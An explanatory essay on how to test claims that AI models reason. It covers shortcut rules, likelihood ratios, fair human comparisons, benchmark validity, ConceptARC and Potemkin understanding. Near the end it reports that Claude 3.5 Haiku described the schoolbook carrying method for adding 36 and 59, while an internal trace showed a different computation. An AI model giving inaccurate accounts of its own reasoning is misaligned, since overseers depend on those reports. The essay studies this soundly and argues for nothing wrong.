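Suppose a company announces that its tutoring program reasons about seesaws like an eight-year-old. The program predicted which side would go down in 100 pictures of a seesaw with a pile of blocks on each side. It got 90 right, the same as the average eight-year-old.

The side with the larger product of blocks and distance from the middle goes down. If one side has four blocks at distance 1 and the other has two blocks at distance 3, the side with two blocks goes down, because 2 × 3 is more than 4 × 1. But in 90 of the company's pictures, the bigger pile goes down, so a program that only counts blocks would also get 90 right.

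### A procedure in eight steps

An evaluator could find out which of these the program does as follows.

1. State the claim and its sense. The company may mean that the program scores like an eight-year-old, makes the same mistakes or uses the same method, and each needs different evidence. Here the claim is that the program applies the balance rule, so its answer should change when someone moves a pile far enough.
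2. Write down the likeliest shortcut. No test excludes every rival to reasoning, but a named rival makes predictions that can turn out wrong. Running very simple programs on the company's pictures is a cheap way to find one.
3. Build items on which reasoning and the shortcut give different answers, such as a small pile far from the middle against a big pile close to it. The bigger pile should still win in some pictures, or a program that always chose the smaller pile would pass.
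4. Fix the scoring in advance, including which result would count against the claim. Otherwise the company can find an excuse for each wrong answer afterwards, as Clever Hans's admirers did.
5. Use unpublished items, so that the program cannot have trained on them.
6. Test eight-year-olds on the same items under the same conditions. If they also do badly on the altered pictures, the program's failure does not distinguish it from a child.
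7. Repeat each item several times, with the piles swapped from left to right and the answer options in a different order. One right answer may be luck, and Ananya mentions a test of 11 language models in which merely reordering the options affected scores.
8. Study the errors, because two programs with the same total may have gone wrong on different pictures for different reasons.

Pfungst's card trials with Hans followed much of this procedure, since calculating and following a cue predicted different results.

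A model's test results can be hard to interpret if no people have taken the same test. In one experiment that Ananya describes, GPT-4 had to add numbers in base nine, where 27 plus 62 is 100. It did better than chance but far worse than in ordinary arithmetic. Most adults would also make more mistakes in base nine, so we can't tell from GPT-4's scores alone how much of the drop is specific to the model.

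Erik Arakelyan and colleagues gave six models pairs of sentences and asked whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair a model got right, they then reworded the second sentence without changing its meaning. On sentences from outside the training data, models changed up to 58 percent of their decisions.

If researchers keep only the pairs a model got right, its score will probably drop after the rewording, because some of those answers were lucky. If a model reliably answered half the questions correctly and picked at random from three options for the rest, a quarter of its right answers would be luck. If it picked at random again after the rewording, it would get two-thirds of those wrong, or about 17 percent of the pairs the researchers had kept. Luck could explain a change of 58 percent only if almost nine in ten of the right answers had been random picks.

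### Why ordinary items may prove nothing

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result under one explanation divided by its probability under the other.

In the seesaw example, suppose a program that reasons sometimes misjudges a distance, so it gets 90 percent of the company's pictures right and 88 percent of the altered ones. The evaluator has a computer draw the altered pictures at random so that the bigger pile wins in 40 percent of them. A program that counts blocks should then get 40 percent of the altered pictures right.

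| | Company's pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Program that reasons | 90% | 88% |
| Program that counts blocks | 90% | 40% |

On one of the company's pictures, the likelihood ratio is 1 for both a right answer (0.90/0.90) and a wrong one (0.10/0.10). Multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them unchanged, so even a thousand such pictures would provide no evidence either way.

On an altered picture, a right answer has a ratio of 0.88/0.40, or 2.2 in favour of reasoning. A wrong answer has a ratio of 0.12/0.60, or 0.2, which favours counting by 5 to 1. The ratios for separate pictures multiply, so for 20 altered pictures:

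- 17 right and 3 wrong: 2.2^17 × 0.2^3 ≈ 5,300, which favours reasoning by about 5,300 to 1.
- 9 right and 11 wrong: 2.2^9 × 0.2^11 ≈ 1/40,000, which favours counting by about 40,000 to 1.

Scores in between are much weaker evidence. Fourteen correct answers favour reasoning by only 4 to 1, and thirteen favour counting by about 3 to 1.

The odds that the program reasons depend on both these figures and what the evaluator had reason to believe beforehand. An evaluator who initially thought counting was a hundred times as likely as reasoning should, after seeing 17 right answers, put the odds at about 53 to 1 in favor of reasoning.

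The calculation assumes that the program was either reasoning or counting blocks. But it may have been unable to make out the altered pictures and guessed. Tossing a coin is almost exactly as likely as counting blocks to give 9 right answers out of 20. The score is therefore strong evidence against reasoning as the table describes it, but no evidence that the program was counting rather than guessing.

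The errors can show whether a program is counting blocks or guessing. A program that counts blocks gets all the pictures wrong in which the pile with fewer blocks is the right answer, and only those. Guessing would produce exactly that pattern in about one in a million sets of 20 pictures.

The calculation also assumes that the items are independent: once we know which method the program uses, success on one item does not make success on another more likely. Suppose the evaluator made the 20 pictures from five drawings by changing only the colours, and the program always got all four versions of a drawing right or all four wrong. If it got 16 pictures right, the evaluator has only five independent results, four right and one wrong. These favour reasoning by less than 5 to 1, whereas treating all 20 pictures as independent would give about 480 to 1.

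A program trained on pictures like the altered ones might learn a new shortcut, such as choosing whichever pile is further out when the distances differ a lot. If this shortcut got 90 percent of the altered pictures right, a score of 17 out of 20 would favour reasoning over the shortcut by only about 1.2 to 1. The evaluator would then need pictures on which the new shortcut also fails, such as ones with two piles on the same side.

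### When the test is at fault

A system can fail a test because of how it is tested, even if it has the ability being measured. Babies let go of toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but they look longer at an object that floats than at one that is supported. Firestone (2020) writes in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that the dropped toys may show only that babies have poor control of their hands. He recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, each taken from experiments on image classifiers.

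Researchers can give the machine a human limitation. Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a network call a cat a dog. This apparent difference in how networks and people see may come partly from our eyes, which blur fine detail. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that would still fool them. These changes also made the cat look more like a dog to people, at least when they saw the picture only briefly.

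Researchers can also test people under the same limitation as a machine. One network labelled a pattern of meaningless stripes "crossword puzzle". It had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and none of them meant "stripes". When Zhou and Firestone showed people such pictures and asked them to choose from a few labels on the list, people chose the network's label more often than chance would predict.

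A fair test sometimes needs different materials for people and for networks. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but below a certain size their accuracy drops suddenly. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on pieces chosen in experiments with people, so researchers concluded that people and networks recognise objects in fundamentally different ways. When Christina Funke and colleagues instead chose pieces using a network's own responses, the network's accuracy dropped suddenly too.

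Likewise, if the seesaw program does badly on the altered pictures, the evaluator can check for other causes before concluding that the program cannot apply the rule.

| Possible cause of failure | How to check |
|---|---|
| It misperceives the picture | Ask how many blocks are in each pile and how far out they are |
| It cannot answer in the required format | Ask which side is painted red, in the same format |
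| It misunderstands the instructions | Explain the task in other words, or show a worked example |

A worked example may give away part of the solution, so the children should get it as well.

Such explanations may become excuses, but an evaluator can test them, as Pfungst's results tested the claim that Hans had lost respect for his questioner. If the program fails because it misperceives distances, it should give wrong distances when asked for them and do better when the question states them in words. If it reports the distances correctly and still chooses the bigger pile, poor perception does not explain the failure.

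Firestone uses a chimpanzee called Nim to illustrate a difference that survived fair testing. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers taught Nim sign language and raised him among people. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar.

In 2018, some image networks failed to learn to tell whether two shapes were the same. Firestone thought they lacked the ability, because blurred vision, a restricted list of answers or unsuitable materials could not explain the failure. He limited his conclusion to that kind of network and allowed that another test might still reveal the ability. His caution was justified, because Tartaglini and colleagues later found that other networks could learn the relation and apply it to unfamiliar shapes.

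Researchers who compare a machine with people need to test the people as carefully as the machine. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics of AI have examined machines' scores sceptically but paid little attention to how researchers select and score the people in these comparisons. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue that rigorous comparisons with people on the same task help support accurate claims about a program's success. Firestone notes that a small child, despite having a human brain, would almost certainly do badly on Brain-Score, which rates networks by how closely they match human behaviour and brain activity.

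Developmental psychologists have long had to infer what babies know without asking them. In *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, Frank (2023) argues that their methods can supplement the usual computational ones and help researchers work out which abstractions lie behind a language model's behaviour.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Many published tests of language models omit parts of this procedure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Reasoning was one of the most common things the benchmarks were meant to measure.

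| What the benchmark's designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were trying to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or ran statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested. When researchers disagree about what a word like "reasoning" means, Bean and colleagues suggest saying what does not count, such as repeating a memorised answer.

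The low figure for statistical tests matters because chance alone can move a score by several points, as in GSM-Symbolic's sets of 100 problems.

Test items chosen for convenience can also be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how the model will do with larger numbers.

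They also apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. They judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They have more doubts about using it as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and its designers did not measure the two skills separately.

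Evaluators can check what a benchmark measures by comparing its scores with those from other tests. Scores should correlate strongly with scores on other tests of the same ability, which psychologists call convergent validity, and much less with scores on tests of different abilities, which they call discriminant validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. If a test of reasoning about seesaws ranked models in the same order as a test of reading small print, the evaluator would have reason to suspect that the seesaw test measured how well models see small details.

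The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to these conferences. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The percentages are therefore approximate, but no plausible correction would raise 16 percent to a majority.

### Right answers from unintended rules

An evaluator can also ask a model for the rule behind its answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside" and "above". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. When *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced the puzzles, people did much better than machines.

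In one puzzle, the correct rule is to remove the highest and lowest objects in the grid, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the same grid as numbers standing for colours, gave a different rule: sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number and remove the first two. That rule fits all the examples only because of how the designers happened to number the colours, and it produced the wrong answer on the new grid.

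In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude looked for the rarest colours and chose the one with the second-lowest number. This time the accidental rule produced the right answer, so Claude would have received full marks on a test that scored only the grid.

Beger and colleagues classified the rules by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong. They tested the models on the grids as numbers and, separately, as pictures, and let the models run code in both cases.

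| Model | Right grids, from numbers | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Right grids, from pictures | Intended rules, from pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who worked from pictures, got 73 percent of the grids right, slightly fewer than o3. About 7 percent of the people's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. If an answer counts only when the grid is right and the rule is the intended one, o3's score falls to about 55 percent and people's to at most 68 percent.

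With pictures, accuracy instead understated how often the models found the intended rule. All three stated the rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the grid's size, so some of their failures came from misperceiving the grid or misapplying the rule rather than from failing to find it.

The comparison with people is weaker than these figures suggest. For about 19 percent of people's right answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules had been unintended, which is unlikely, the human figure would be about 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. People also never saw the numbers that the models used in their shortcuts, and might have used some of the same shortcuts if they had.

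Beger and colleagues reply that they are criticising others' claim that high scores on grids written as numbers are evidence that models reason with humanlike abstractions. The models' rules count against that claim whether or not the same patterns would have misled people.

An unintended rule is not necessarily a bad one, since it may describe the examples perfectly well. Its value depends on whether it still works when irrelevant details change. To test this, an evaluator could renumber the colours and give the puzzle again. A solver that removes the highest and lowest objects would give the same answer in the new numbering, while one that sorts by colour number might not.

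Individual answers also varied a good deal. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, the rule for a puzzle fell into the same class every time in only about 55 percent of cases, although the overall percentages were stable. One strange rule is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually solves that puzzle. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A more basic objection is that a model may not have used the rule it states. Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in more than 90 percent of the cases they examined, but a model could reach a grid by one method and then describe another that gives the same result.

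### Definitions that do not carry over to use

A pupil who can define a concept correctly can usually recognise examples of it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether the same is true of language models. The title refers to the fake villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports a test in which seven models defined 32 concepts and then had to classify, produce and edit examples of them. The definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. The paper's main measure, the potemkin rate, is the share of questions about using a concept that a model gets wrong after defining it correctly. If a model defined 30 concepts correctly, answered ten such questions about each and got 90 of the 300 wrong, its rate would be 30 percent. The paper reports high rates for every model and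 in every subject tested.

The result is a reason not to accept an explanation as proof of understanding. The seesaw program may have been trained on hundreds of textbooks that state the balance rule, so it could state the rule correctly and still choose the bigger pile. The ConceptARC rules are better evidence in this respect because a solver has to work them out from the examples.

But a high potemkin rate does not show that a model has no grasp of a concept. Students can also define irony and then misjudge whether a remark is ironic, so a model's rate needs to be compared with the rate among people who also gave correct definitions. Questions about using a concept may be harder than defining it, or require other skills. For example, a model that can define a palindrome, a word that reads the same backwards, may fail to produce one because it processes text in chunks and keeps poor track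 of single letters.

One correct definition is also weak evidence that a person or a model understands a concept. In the paper's simulation, a model must answer more opening questions correctly before it is tested on ten others. This is closer to how a careful teacher would test a student, and it can show how many opening questions an examiner needs before success on them predicts success on the rest.

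A model that defines a concept but misapplies it may be reciting words it cannot use, or it may know the concept and fail at another step. In ConceptARC's picture tasks, for example, models stated rules that they failed to carry out, at least partly because they had trouble reading the grid. Testing the other steps separately, as with the seesaw program, would help distinguish these explanations.

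### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes examine the calculations inside a model as well as its answers to questions. In 2025, a team at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable copy of parts of the network, in which single units respond to recognisable things, such as a number ending in 6, and then traced how the units affected one another. They found two parallel paths.

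1. One path works with rough sizes. It combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and narrows the total down to a range, say from 88 to 97.
2. The other path works with last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. The model combines the two results. Any ten whole numbers in a row include exactly one that ends in 5, and between 88 and 97 that number is 95.

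When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The team found no sign of that method in the trace.

A test that scored only the answer could not have revealed this, since both methods give 95. The trace also strengthens the objection to relying on stated rules. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 is consistent with its answer, so it would have passed a check like the one Beger and colleagues made, but it was wrong about how the model had calculated.

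Claude probably learned to describe addition from people's explanations and learned to add separately, by predicting the right number, so its false description is not evidence that it cannot add. If anything, the trace is evidence against the idea that Claude had merely memorised this sum, because the last-digit path works for any pair of numbers ending in 6 and 9. The team also found the same units active in other kinds of text that required adding such numbers. Children also memorise that 6 and 9 make 15 and use that fact within a more general method.

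We can't tell from the trace whether Claude's addition counts as reasoning. By the definition used here, it counts to the extent that the answer changes correctly when the numbers change. If a child uses the schoolbook method, Claude doesn't add the way the child does, but their scores might still be similar.

The team's tracing method captured only part of the model's calculation, even for short questions, and interpreting the results took hours of human work. The method relies on a readable copy of the model that may differ from the original, so researchers check it by suppressing units in the real model and seeing whether the answer changes as expected. Outsiders usually cannot trace a company's private model or run these checks on it.

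Firestone warns that looking inside a network can also mislead. Researchers found that networks represent altered photographs quite differently than people do and concluded that the two see differently, but part of the difference may come from details that human eyes cannot detect. He recommends combining such evidence with tests of behaviour. Tracing how the model adds 36 and 59 does not show what it does with two ten-digit numbers, and asking it to add them is the quickest way to find out whether it can.
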